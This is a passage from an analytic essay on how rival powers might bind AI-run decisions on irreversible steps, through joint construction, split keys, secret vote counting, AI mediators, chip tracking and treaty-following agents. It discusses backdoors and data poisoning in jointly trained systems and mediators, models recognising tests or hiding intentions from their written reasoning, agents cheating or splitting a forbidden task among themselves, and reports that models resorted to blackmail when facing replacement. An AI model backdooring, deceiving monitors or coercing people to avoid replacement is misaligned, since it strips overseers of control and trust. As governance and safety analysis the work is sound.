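Tim Freeman, writing on the same mailing list as Dai, proposed a way for one AI system, A, to prove its program to another, B. A agrees to let a new machine replace it. A and B watch the construction and see that the machine runs the published program. A then gives the machine all its resources and shuts down.

In 2009, Dai pointed out that two systems could use the same technique to merge, and called it secure joint construction:

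1. A and B bargain until they agree on a decision procedure.
2. They build a machine together, and each checks that it runs that procedure.
3. Each transfers its resources to the machine. For a power, these would include its forces, laboratories and launch codes.
4. The old systems shut down.

Dai assumed that the technology for monitoring the construction would exist. Even with that technology, the method only assures A that the new program has no hidden past. B may already have made secret arrangements, such as paying a contractor to release an organism.

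### Preventing a cheat at the handover

Dai proposes programming the machine so that neither power can lose by transferring its forces in the third step, even though transferring first seems to leave it at the other's mercy. If only one power transfers, the machine acts exactly as that power would have acted. It follows the shared procedure only if both transfer.

With the payoffs in the table, both powers get 2 if both transfer. If only A does, the machine acts on A's behalf alone, so both get 0, just as they would if neither transferred. A therefore gains 2 by transferring if B does too, and loses nothing if B doesn't. The order doesn't matter, because if A transfers on Monday and B on Tuesday, the machine acts on A's behalf in the meantime.

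To act as A would have, the machine must contain A's way of making decisions, which B could study during construction. It must also be able to detect whether B has transferred everything. If B hands over 95% of its forces and hides the rest, the machine will treat the transfer as complete and stop protecting A. One of Dai's readers objected that the powers could confirm a transfer only by trusting everyone who owes allegiance to either of them. B could also shut down its old system in public and keep a copy.

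Another reader suggested transferring resources gradually and visibly. If each power hands over 1% of its missiles at a time, a power that stops early gains very little. This works less well for things a power can't divide or give up, such as knowledge of how to make a new weapon.

### Merging compared with reading each other's programs

Dai conjectured that AI systems could achieve the same cooperation by reading each other's source code as by merging. Systems that could read each other's code would probably all adopt the same decision procedure, and would then amount to one machine spread over several places.

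Readers tested the conjecture by comparing the merger game with the program game. In the merger game, each player names a joint plan, which specifies every player's action, and a fallback for itself. The players carry out the plan if they all name the same one, and otherwise use their fallbacks. If the players don't randomise over what they submit, both games can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least its threat point.

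One reader then noticed that the program game allows more outcomes if players randomise. In the earlier voting example, A gets 3 and B gets 1 under three-of-five, A gets 1 and B gets 3 under four-of-five, and both get 0 without a rule. Suppose each power submits the same program together with a random number, either 0 or 1. The programs add the two numbers and choose three-of-five if the sum is even and four-of-five if it is odd. As long as one power chooses its number at random, the other can't influence the odds, so each gets 2 on average. In the merger game, a plan could only tell A and B to toss separate coins. Their coins would disagree half the time, leaving them without a rule, so each would get 1 on average.

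The joint machine can fix this by tossing a single coin for both powers. The readers proved that, with this change, the two games support the same outcomes. Dai added that the program game's version works only if the powers submit their numbers simultaneously, since a power that chose second could pick the winning number. The powers could prevent this by committing to their numbers before revealing them, as in the traffic filter of Cankaya and colleagues.

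Merging therefore doesn't make new deals possible. If it has an advantage, it must be that a new machine is easier to check than an old one.

### What the joint system should pursue

In Dai's original proposal, the new system maximises a weighted average of the old systems' utility functions, which score how good each outcome is. Seven weeks later, Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, showed that this can fail. Suppose one AI wants to turn at least 60% of the universe into paperclips, another wants at least 60% staples, and neither cares about anything else. If paperclips have a 55% chance of success and staples 45%, a system that gives both goals equal weight will always make paperclips, so the staple-maker would refuse to merge. Both might agree to choose the goal by coin toss, but they would have to toss the coin before the new system starts, because the system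 itself would always choose paperclips.

Differences in belief cause similar trouble. In Dai's second example, two AI systems find a locked safe. Each values the contents at 3 and the cost of trying one combination at 2, and each is 90% sure of a different combination. Separately, each would try its own guess, because it expects the attempt to return 2.7, more than the cost. A merged system that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance. It would expect only 1.35 from trying either one, less than the cost, so it would try neither. Both systems can see this in advance and would refuse to merge.

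AI systems may also have no explicit utility functions to average. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* predicts that AI systems will cooperate much more easily than people, for example by combining their utility functions. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* replies that AI systems seem increasingly unlikely to have explicit utility functions.

The three-of-five rule avoids these problems because it combines votes and lets each power keep its own goals and estimates. For irreversible steps, the powers could jointly build only the part that counts the votes and releases the order.

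### Joint custody of the weights

If the powers train a network together, none of them should be able to run or alter it alone. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a tamper-proof enclosure and a "guarantee processor" to AI chips. Weights could leave a device only in encrypted form, and only specified devices could decrypt them. A quorum of states could control the rules that the processor enforces.

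Rivals who can't agree on one guarantee processor could use two. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a design in which two rival blocs each make a processor to the same specification, and the device locks if the processors' outputs differ. The mechanism that compares the outputs sits inside nested enclosures, also made by different blocs. A secret flaw in one processor does its maker little good unless the other has the same flaw. But either bloc could stop the system by making its own processor give a wrong answer. Everyone would see the device lock, and the powers could find the faulty processor by repeating the calculation on other machines.

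Theft is much harder to notice, because copying the weights leaves the original intact. The same report suggests taking apart one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random. If a saboteur has altered 1,000 of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. But stealing a model may take only one altered device, which the inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of picking. The thief couldn't issue valid orders with the copy, but could use it to search privately for inputs that fool the joint system.

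### Splitting the key

The powers could also keep their systems separate and share control of the key that authorises the step. In 1979, Adi Shamir published a standard way to split a key. Any three of five powers can recover the key if each holds the value of key + *bx* + *cx*² at a different nonzero *x*, where *b* and *c* are random. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number. If the prime is 7, the key is 5, *b* is 2 and *c* is 3, the shares at *x* = 1 to 5 are 3, 0, 3, 5 and 6. Any three shares determine the formula and therefore the key. Two shares fit exactly one formula for each possible key, so two powers that pool their shares learn nothing about the key.

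Whoever reassembled the key could keep it, so a real system would use threshold signatures. Each power signs the order with its own share, and any three partial signatures combine into one valid signature without anyone seeing the whole key. The powers would also have to generate the shares jointly, because anyone who created them alone would know the key.

The threshold affects reliability as well as safety. If each power has an independent 90% chance of responding in time, at least three of five will respond 99% of the time, but all five only 59% of the time. If a thief has an independent 5% chance of stealing each share, the chance of getting at least three is about 0.1%. If the scheme lets the powers check each partial signature, they could identify which power sent a bad one. They would detect stolen shares only when an order appeared with a valid signature and no record of three approvals,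 which might be too late.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that controls such as remotely slowing chips should require approval from several countries, because a single holder could use them against commercial rivals or legitimate research. *Resourced Authority* (2026) gives authority over an AI system to whoever holds the key that signs its licence, which could be several representatives together. It notes that hardware can record which model ran and how much computing it used, but not whether harm occurred. Key-holders would similarly have to judge for themselves whether an order really was for a field trial. Shared control is less ready for use on the training of AI systems. Ansari found no prototype that puts training runs under several parties' cryptographic control, and no settled answer to what happens when a signatory stops responding.

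### Computing the vote in secret

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their inputs without showing the inputs to anyone. The five powers could use it if they feared retaliation for their votes. Each power writes 1 for yes or 0 for no, then splits its vote into five random-looking numbers that add up to it, in arithmetic that wraps round to 0 after 99. A yes might become 37, 82, 5, 60 and 17, which add up to 201, or 1 after wrapping. The power keeps one number and sends one to each of the others. Every power adds up the five numbers it now holds and announces the total. The five totals add up, after wrapping, to the number of yes votes.

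This simple version is easy to sabotage. If only two powers approve a step, B can raise the count to three by adding 1 to its announced total, which will look as random as before. B could also enter a vote of 2. Stronger protocols attach a secret check to each number, which an altered total would almost certainly fail, and require a zero-knowledge proof that each vote is 0 or 1. B can still abandon the calculation if it expects to lose. The others would see that the calculation had failed, though some protocols don't reveal who was responsible.

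The powers could use the same method to average their estimates without publishing them, but B could still enter a false estimate. The result also wouldn't restrain anyone unless the powers connected it to the split key, so that the calculation produces a valid signature only with at least three yes votes.

### An AI mediator

Cryptographic protocols work best for short calculations, whereas many disputes between powers require judgment. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) suggests using an AI model as the trusted third party. The model would keep no memory between uses, and limits on its inputs and outputs would prevent it from revealing private information. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, a strong country could show its army to such a mediator, which would tell the rival only what share of the territory to offer, without revealing the country's weak point.

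Developers have begun to build parts of this. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) runs a model inside secure hardware and gives several parties evidence of what it computed. *Auditor in a box* is a demonstration in which an open-source language model carries out agreed commands on private data, though its makers say it isn't ready for regular use. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that secure hardware was designed to protect one customer from a cloud provider. Two users who distrust each other can share a machine if they agree in advance on open code for it to run. This doesn't work when each must contribute secret code, as a power might if it wanted the mediator to use its private forecasting system.

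The mediator's trainer could plant a backdoor in it, and the hardware's maker could falsify the evidence the hardware produces. The powers could look for bias by giving the mediator the same dispute with the names of A and B swapped, or by comparing mediators that different powers had trained. These tests would catch ordinary favouritism but not a backdoor triggered only by a secret input.

Any participant could also misuse an honest mediator. Even if the mediator answers only "deal" or "no deal", B can find A's minimum to within one unit by proposing at most seven different divisions of 100 units. A series of failed proposals would look suspicious, and the powers could limit each side to one or two proposals.

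### AI as the missing enforcer

The most ambitious use of a joint system is to give it control of the weapons. The 2026 essay *Freeing Thucydides* argues that giving AI this control could end the trap in which a declining power attacks a rising one. Inside a country, the government punishes people who break contracts, which solves the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell described. The American states jointly created a federal government with power over them, but rival great powers have never had an institution they could trust with that much force. An AI system might be able to follow an agreed set of rules indefinitely, which no human institution can promise.

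Conflicting goals needn't prevent such a deal, since even complete opponents would prefer a lottery with suitable odds to a destructive war, unless one values the other's losses for their own sake. Political leaders might not need to place any new trust in AI to accept the deal. By then they would already depend on AI to run their armies and economies, and the systems they trusted would explain why the deal was better than the alternative.

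The argument is strongest on verification, because checks only have to be good enough to make a deal better than no deal. Earlier, A needed 98% confidence in B because betrayal was worth −98 to it, keeping the rule together was worth 2 and having no deal was worth 0. If having no deal means a war worth −50 to each side, the required confidence falls to (−50 + 98)/(2 + 98), or 48%. The chance of detection needed to deter B also falls. If a successful betrayal is worth 200 to B, it drops from 99% to (200 − 2)/(200 + 50), or 79%. Powers that fear a terrible war can therefore accept checks that would be far too weak if they had less to fear from having no deal.

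But giving the joint system all the weapons makes betrayal worse. If sabotage would let B rule A forever, and A values that outcome at −10,000, the confidence A needs rises to 99.5%, even if the alternative is war. Imperfect verification is much easier to justify for a limited agreement that leaves each power able to defend itself.

### Sabotage of a jointly trained system

*Freeing Thucydides* acknowledges that a power could subtly sabotage a jointly trained system, but argues that large-scale concealment is hard and that powerful AI systems would be good at inspecting each other. A backdoor doesn't need large-scale concealment, though. It might take only some poisoned training examples or a secret pattern in the numbers that training starts from.

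Joint construction closes some of these openings. The powers can generate the random numbers together, and can reject training data unless two of them collected it independently. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* recommends that rivals designing hardware together justify every choice in detail, so that a choice with no good technical reason stands out. It mentions suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. The same practice would help with training, but many training choices rest on trial and error, so a saboteur could defend a bad one by saying that it worked better.

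The damage from a surviving backdoor depends on what the powers build. If one jointly trained system makes the decision, B can use the backdoor to get any step approved. If five separately trained systems vote, a backdoor in one gives B a single vote, which in the earlier example raises the chance of a harmful step only from 3% to 12%. Separate training also makes the systems less likely to share the same errors. For decisions on irreversible steps, it therefore seems safer for the powers to build the vote counter jointly but train the voting systems separately.

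B could also contribute honestly to the joint project while secretly building something better. A proposal in Lawfare is meant to remove the incentive to do so by making a joint American and Chinese AI laboratory the best in the world, so that neither country falls behind by relying on it. Either country could still take the shared results home and improve on them privately.

### War before the deal is ready

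One reader of *Freeing Thucydides* objected that rising stakes may make losing seem intolerable, so that the situation "ends in fire" before anyone reaches a deal. The reader asked why AI should improve coordination faster than it increases the danger that one side will take everything. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also warns that advances in AI could upset the balance of power and make great-power war more likely.

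The essay accepts that faster change makes commitment problems worse, but expects the higher stakes to push powers towards negotiation too. But wanting a deal more doesn't make the new system quicker to build and check. In Powell's example, a state would rather fight than wait if waiting raised its rival's chance of victory by more than 25 percentage points. If that chance grows by three points a month, it rises by 18 points in six months and 36 in a year, so the state would rather fight than wait a year for the system to be built. The necessary hardware could take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop chips that meter their own use for treaties, and another four years to deploy them widely.

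This gives the powers a reason to start with split keys and a simple vote counter, which need no new kind of AI. *Freeing Thucydides* also expects agreements to start small and grow, but concedes that one power might gain a decisive advantage first.

### Permanent rule by whoever made the deal

A joint system strong enough to prevent war could also prevent any later change of government. Unlike earlier empires, it wouldn't collapse or face outside rivals. *Freeing Thucydides* warns that the settlement would serve whoever held power when it was made, however bad their goals. If the AI systems were loyal to the major powers' leaders rather than to their countries, those leaders could divide the world among themselves and take everyone else's share.

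Some readers of the essay were more optimistic. One argued that deals would protect people from a future shaped by ruthless competition and let them keep most of what they value. That may be true for people whose interests the negotiators represent, but a fair vote among five powers would not protect people whom all five ignore.

*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a 2026 proposal, combines a joint international body with off-switches that states control collectively, so that neither the body nor any single state can become a tyrant. With five powers, any three might be able to shut the joint system down. But those three could then end the agreement whenever they thought they could defeat the other two, and fear of this would bring back much of the original commitment problem. Making the system impossible to remove would strengthen the commitment, but would leave the powers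 no way to correct a bad one.

Limiting the system to irreversible steps would leave most political questions open, and a vote counter that holds a key has much less power to abuse than a machine that commands armies. But this limit may be hard to keep. *Freeing Thucydides* predicts that once such agreements begin, powers will keep extending them, perhaps very quickly, until most questions are permanently settled.

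## Making the rule bind the whole power over time

Even if A has verified the program that B displays, or helped to build it, A still needs to check two of the four claims behind "B is bound": that nothing else in B can take the irreversible step, and that the other claims will stay true.

### Ways round a verified program

B can keep the displayed program honest and still act alone, in at least four ways:

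- It runs a second decision system on computers that it never declared, and its forces obey that system.
- Its leaders keep an override, such as a launch code or a direct line to a loyal general.
- It uses a proxy, such as a private company or an AI agent that nominally belongs to one.
- It sets the step in motion before the inspection, like the contractor paid to release an organism in a year's time.

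Secret projects have usually needed many people, any of whom might talk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that relies partly on whistleblowers. The treaty voids any contract that would silence them and offers them and their families asylum. But a power run by AI has fewer people who could refuse an order or report it. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) points out that AI agents loyal only to their state have little reason to fear foreign sanctions or prosecution, and are less likely to leak. It cites experiments in which AI agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did.

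When a power acts through a proxy, it is hard to prove who was behind the step. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that a treaty could hold each state responsible for every AI agent operating from its territory, which would give B a reason to police its own companies. Checks of B's program can't reveal a contractor hired beforehand, but inspectors might still find physical evidence, such as a stock of the organism.

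### What chip tracking can find

Undeclared computers are the best studied of these routes. *How to Catch a GPU* examines eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements by controlling specialised AI chips. It argues that inspectors will probably be able to control declared chips, because they can cut the power to a whole site if monitoring fails. It also argues that states could track new chips, since one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

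Finding chips that are already hidden is much harder. The research group Epoch AI has traced nearly 16 million of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that further tracing would still leave around a million unaccounted for.

The chance of finding a hidden site depends on its size. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs a large cooling plant that satellites can see. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that inspectors can't rule out even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state actively conceals them.

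These limits matter less for a treaty on training, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, while a hidden decision system only has to run a model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold the model, and 16 would leave some memory for running it. The smallest site that satellites can reliably find is about 600 times larger. The strictest of the eight proposals, the draft by Scher and colleagues, starts monitoring at about 16 H100s, so a slightly smaller system would escape it even if enforcement were perfect. Hashing the traffic of declared data centres, as Cankaya and colleagues propose, would not reveal a computer somewhere else. Monitoring chips would also miss a launch code kept by a president, since using it takes no chips.

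### Checking the means of action

A could instead check that the equipment needed for the step won't work without joint approval. For example, each missile launcher could have a lock that opens only with a signature made from three of the five key shares. The lock would block an unapproved launch whether the order came from the displayed program, a hidden computer or the president.

This works best when the step requires equipment that is large, scarce and hard to replace:

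| Irreversible step | What B needs | What inspectors could control |
|---|---|---|
| First strike | Launchers and warheads | Numbers, locations, seals and locks |
| Switching on an AI system that may resist shutdown | Possibly thousands of chips | Large chip sites and their power supply |
| Releasing an engineered organism | A small laboratory and a sample | Declared laboratories and stocks |
| Publishing a weapon design | One copy of the file | Very little |

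Arms control offers the most experience with the first row. The INF and START I treaties on nuclear missiles combined inspections with satellites and other remote sensing. Scher and colleagues model their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member request an inspection anywhere on another member's territory. Their draft requires a country to admit inspectors within 24 hours and lets officials search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. That could stop B from moving a launcher unnoticed, but B could destroy a sample of an organism in minutes.

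The draft also requires an executive council to approve inspections by consensus. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Five powers would do better to let any two of them order an inspection without the consent of the power being inspected.

Because B owns the launchers, its engineers could replace the locks on its weapons. Inspectors would have to visit at intervals shorter than the time a replacement takes, or rely on seals that report tampering at once. Locks also can't distinguish a first strike from retaliation, so if B were attacked, it would need other powers' permission to retaliate, possibly including the attacker's. B would therefore probably insist on keeping some weapons unlocked. The powers could limit these to the number needed for retaliation, too few to disarm a rival, but B could still use them first.

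### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

If the powers can't lock all the equipment, they could try to bind everyone who might operate it. Maas and Olasunkanmi propose treaty-following AI agents, which generally obey their principals (the people or institutions they act for) but refuse to do anything that would violate a particular treaty. Before accepting a goal or taking an action, such an agent would write out which provisions might apply and consider how to interpret them. If the text was unclear, it could consult a tribunal's rulings. It would then estimate the chance of a breach and refuse if it exceeded an agreed level.

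This would spread the shared rule well beyond the program that casts B's vote. If the agents in B's laboratories, supply depots and missile forces all worked this way, they could refuse a secret order at every stage. Coverage would have to be broad, because otherwise B could route the order through a department that didn't use treaty-following agents. Maas and Olasunkanmi mostly analyse agents deployed by states in particular areas, but a rule against irreversible steps would need to cover private agents too.

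#### Whether the agents would refuse

*Treaty-Following AI* considers today's agents too unreliable for this but expects more capable ones soon. Some evidence suggests that AI has legal skill. When researchers anonymously entered AI-written briefs in the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law, the judges gave them average to superior scores but found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation.

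It is harder to know whether an agent's written reasoning determines its decision. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that language models could correctly describe the method for identifying customary international law, then fail to use it. Training that penalises visible bad intentions can also teach a model to leave them out of its written reasoning. *Mind The Gap* (2026) likewise argues that the proposal's technical gap is the assumption that an AI can reflect on legal questions and decide to refuse.

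Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that the powers may not need to understand the reasoning and could instead test the agents until all parties accept the answers, much as people assess a judge by the consistency of the rulings. But a program may recognise a test, and B needs only one agent to make a mistake. Suppose each agent wrongly permits a forbidden step 1% of the time, independently of the others. If B gives the order to 300 agents, at least one will accept it about 95% of the time. Copies of one model would make more similar errors, but small changes in wording can alter a model's answer, so B could also keep rephrasing the order.

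B could also divide the task among several agents, so that one grows the organism, another ships it and a third opens the container. Each might conclude that its own part is legal and that any violation is another agent's responsibility.

#### Who interprets the treaty, and who answers for a breach

By default, agents would follow the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which tells interpreters to consider a text's ordinary meaning, its context and purpose, and how the parties have applied it. Several readings may be defensible, and Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that states would deploy agents that chose among those readings without regard to the states' interests. The agents of five powers could therefore disagree about whether a field trial counts as a release.

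A power could also tamper with the evidence. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, has published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence AI models. Tests found that leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. B could similarly flood the internet with false accounts of how the powers apply their treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests limiting agents to authenticated records and creating a tribunal whose rulings they must follow. The tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases in advance, so the powers could settle the field-trial question before it arose.

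International law is also unclear about whether B would be responsible for its agents' violations. A state is responsible for its own organs and for those acting under its control, but the official commentary on these rules says that an act of state must involve some human action or omission. Maas and Olasunkanmi think the agents' actions could still be attributed to B, since the agents depend on B's computers and follow its instructions. They recommend that the treaty name the agents it covers and attribute their actions to the state. Otherwise a sophisticated agent might argue that the treaty doesn't bind it, because it is neither a party to it nor part of a state that is.

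#### How this differs from a joint decision

The powers no longer have to watch every order that B's officials give, but they must still verify that all of B's agents are treaty-following. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest connecting the agents to a certified server that would audit their legal judgments at random, but agents in a hidden data centre would never connect to it.

Even if every treaty-following agent worked perfectly, each would decide for itself whether the treaty allows an action, so the powers' judgments would not be combined into one decision. If the treaty banned only "unreasonably dangerous" steps, the most optimistic agent could go ahead, which is the unilateralist's curse again. The treaty could avoid this by forbidding agents to help with any listed step unless the order carries a valid joint signature. Agents would then only have to recognise the step and check the signature.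 Humans in B could still take the step themselves, so the physical checks would remain necessary.

### How an update can remove the commitment

The proofs, tests and audits of B's program apply to only one version of it. Suppose B retrains the program a month later on new data, and the new version classifies the release of an engineered organism as a field trial. B has broken no rule, because nobody has proposed a release, and B's own officials may not know about the change. The release itself could be the first visible sign of it. A dishonest B could make the same change on purpose and describe it as a security patch.

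Even a small risk per update adds up. If each update has a 2% chance of removing the commitment unnoticed, monthly updates leave a 78% chance that the commitment survives one year and a 30% chance that it survives five. For a 98% chance of surviving five years, the risk per update would have to be about one in 3,000.

Years of good behaviour would not show that a power will keep following the rule. Leskelä argues that when the stakes rise over time, most agents would prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they plan to do later. A power also has less incentive to protect its reputation as it becomes able to eliminate the other side.

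### Frozen systems, repeated checks and successors

One answer is to forbid changes. This suits the vote counter, which needs only a few lines of code and a proof, though the powers would still have to replace its signature scheme if someone broke it. It works much less well for the network that estimates whether a step is dangerous. A frozen network would have no information about new weapons or new biology, and attackers would have years to search for inputs that fool it. Treaty-following agents would also need to learn about later agreements between the parties. As B's other systems improved, its leaders might start taking advice from a newer one and keep the frozen program only for show.

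The powers could instead recheck the program at every change, and keep the old version in charge until the others approve the new one. They would have to repeat most of the checks each time, because a small edit to a network's weights can plant a backdoor. At the same 2% risk per update, making two updates a year instead of twelve would raise the chance that the commitment survives five years from 30% to 82%. Rivals might delay approval to hold B back, so the agreement would need a deadline and a list of acceptable grounds for refusal. For urgent repairs, B could suspend the program's power to approve steps until the others had checked the new version, since refraining from those steps for a few weeks is usually safer than relying on an unchecked program.

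The most ambitious approach is to make each program bind its successor. The old program would hold B's share of the signing key and pass it on only to a program that came with a proof of compliance. That proof would also have to cover later successors, which Löb's theorem makes difficult. Suppose the successor accepts any program it can prove safe using the same axioms as the old program. To prove that the successor will accept only safe programs, the old program must prove that if those axioms prove a program safe, it really is safe. By Löb's theorem, the axioms can prove this implication for a particular program only if they already prove that program safe.

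The powers can avoid this by requiring each program to prove only that it issues no order without three approvals, and that it passes the key only to a program with a proof of the same two things. The programs wouldn't have to prove that the axioms are reliable, because the powers would accept that themselves, as mathematicians do. The chain of proofs could cover the vote counter, but not the network's judgment of what is dangerous. It would also bind B only as long as B's weapons refused orders without the key. Otherwise B could build a new system from scratch and command them without it.

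Maas and Olasunkanmi ask whether treaty-following agents that work on AI research could ensure that all later models follow the treaty too. This might require more access and authority than most states would grant, and a misaligned agent could abuse that power. In tests, some leading models have resorted to blackmail when faced with replacement by a newer version. An agent able to stop its successors from abandoning the rule might also block changes to it that all five powers wanted.

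### Leaving the agreement

Even if every successor obeys the rule, the powers may later want to leave or change it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most only regulate how a single state may leave. If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention generally requires all parties to consent to a withdrawal, unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state can also cite a fundamental change of circumstances, but only one that nobody foresaw and that radically transforms its obligations. Finke gives one likely example, an outsider gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. For the five powers, that outsider could be a sixth power that becomes able to take the irreversible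 step.

The main argument for an exit clause is that a power with no lawful way out may cheat in secret instead of giving notice, which would warn the others. But the warning helps only if it comes early enough. Suppose the others need nine months to prepare a defence against a step that B needs six months to prepare. If they were sure that B would start preparing only after it left, three months' notice would be enough. If B could prepare in secret before then, they would need nine months' notice.

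Proposals differ on how much notice of withdrawal a state should give. Finke recommends four months for a treaty limiting AI training, because that is about how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build, and members need time to respond if an outsider starts building one. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months. During that time, the departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters, and afterwards the remaining members may still sabotage or attack any project aimed at superintelligence. These terms make it much harder for a state to leave and then build superintelligence, but they may also deter states from joining. Enforcement could also fail, as it did when North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and developed nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

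B's notice could also set off the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. Each power promised to follow the rule only if the other four did, so all five commitments might lapse as soon as B announced its departure. The agreement should therefore keep all five powers, including B, bound until the notice period ends.

A fixed end date has a similar weakness. Finke notes that it is easy to verify and has good precedents. But it encourages a build-up before the new talks, and it could make each power fear that another would take an irreversible step the day after the rule expires. It would be safer for the old rule to continue until the powers agree on a new one, though this favours whichever power likes the old rule best.

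### Changing a mistaken rule

Amendments let the powers correct mistakes without anyone leaving, but the powers can also use them to get around the rule. If a step needs four of five votes but an amendment needs only three, three powers could lower the threshold to three and then approve the step. Amendments should therefore be at least as hard to pass as the decisions they affect.

If amendments are too hard to pass, mistakes will last. Suppose the rule has a serious flaw and each of the five powers has an independent 80% chance of recognising it and voting for the correction. The correction would pass 74% of the time if it needed four votes, but only 33% of the time if it needed all five. If the vote had to be unanimous, a power that benefits from the flaw could also block the correction forever. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a review conference every three years and lets a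 technical body change detailed definitions, subject to the council's veto. The five powers could update their list of irreversible steps in a similar way, as long as removing a step from the list was as hard as approving that step.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that advanced technology could make a bad political settlement much less likely to break down than in the past. Once people had invented all the major technologies, new inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power. Better forecasting would help rulers avoid the mistakes that led their predecessors to lose power. If humanity spread to other star systems and defence there was much easier than attack, rivals might never be able to overturn the settlement by force.

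If the powers gave up the ability to amend the rule, a mistaken threshold could block useful steps, such as releasing an organism that would stop a plague, for as long as the agreement lasted. Giving up that ability would itself be an irreversible step, and the powers should make it at least as hard to approve as any other irreversible step.
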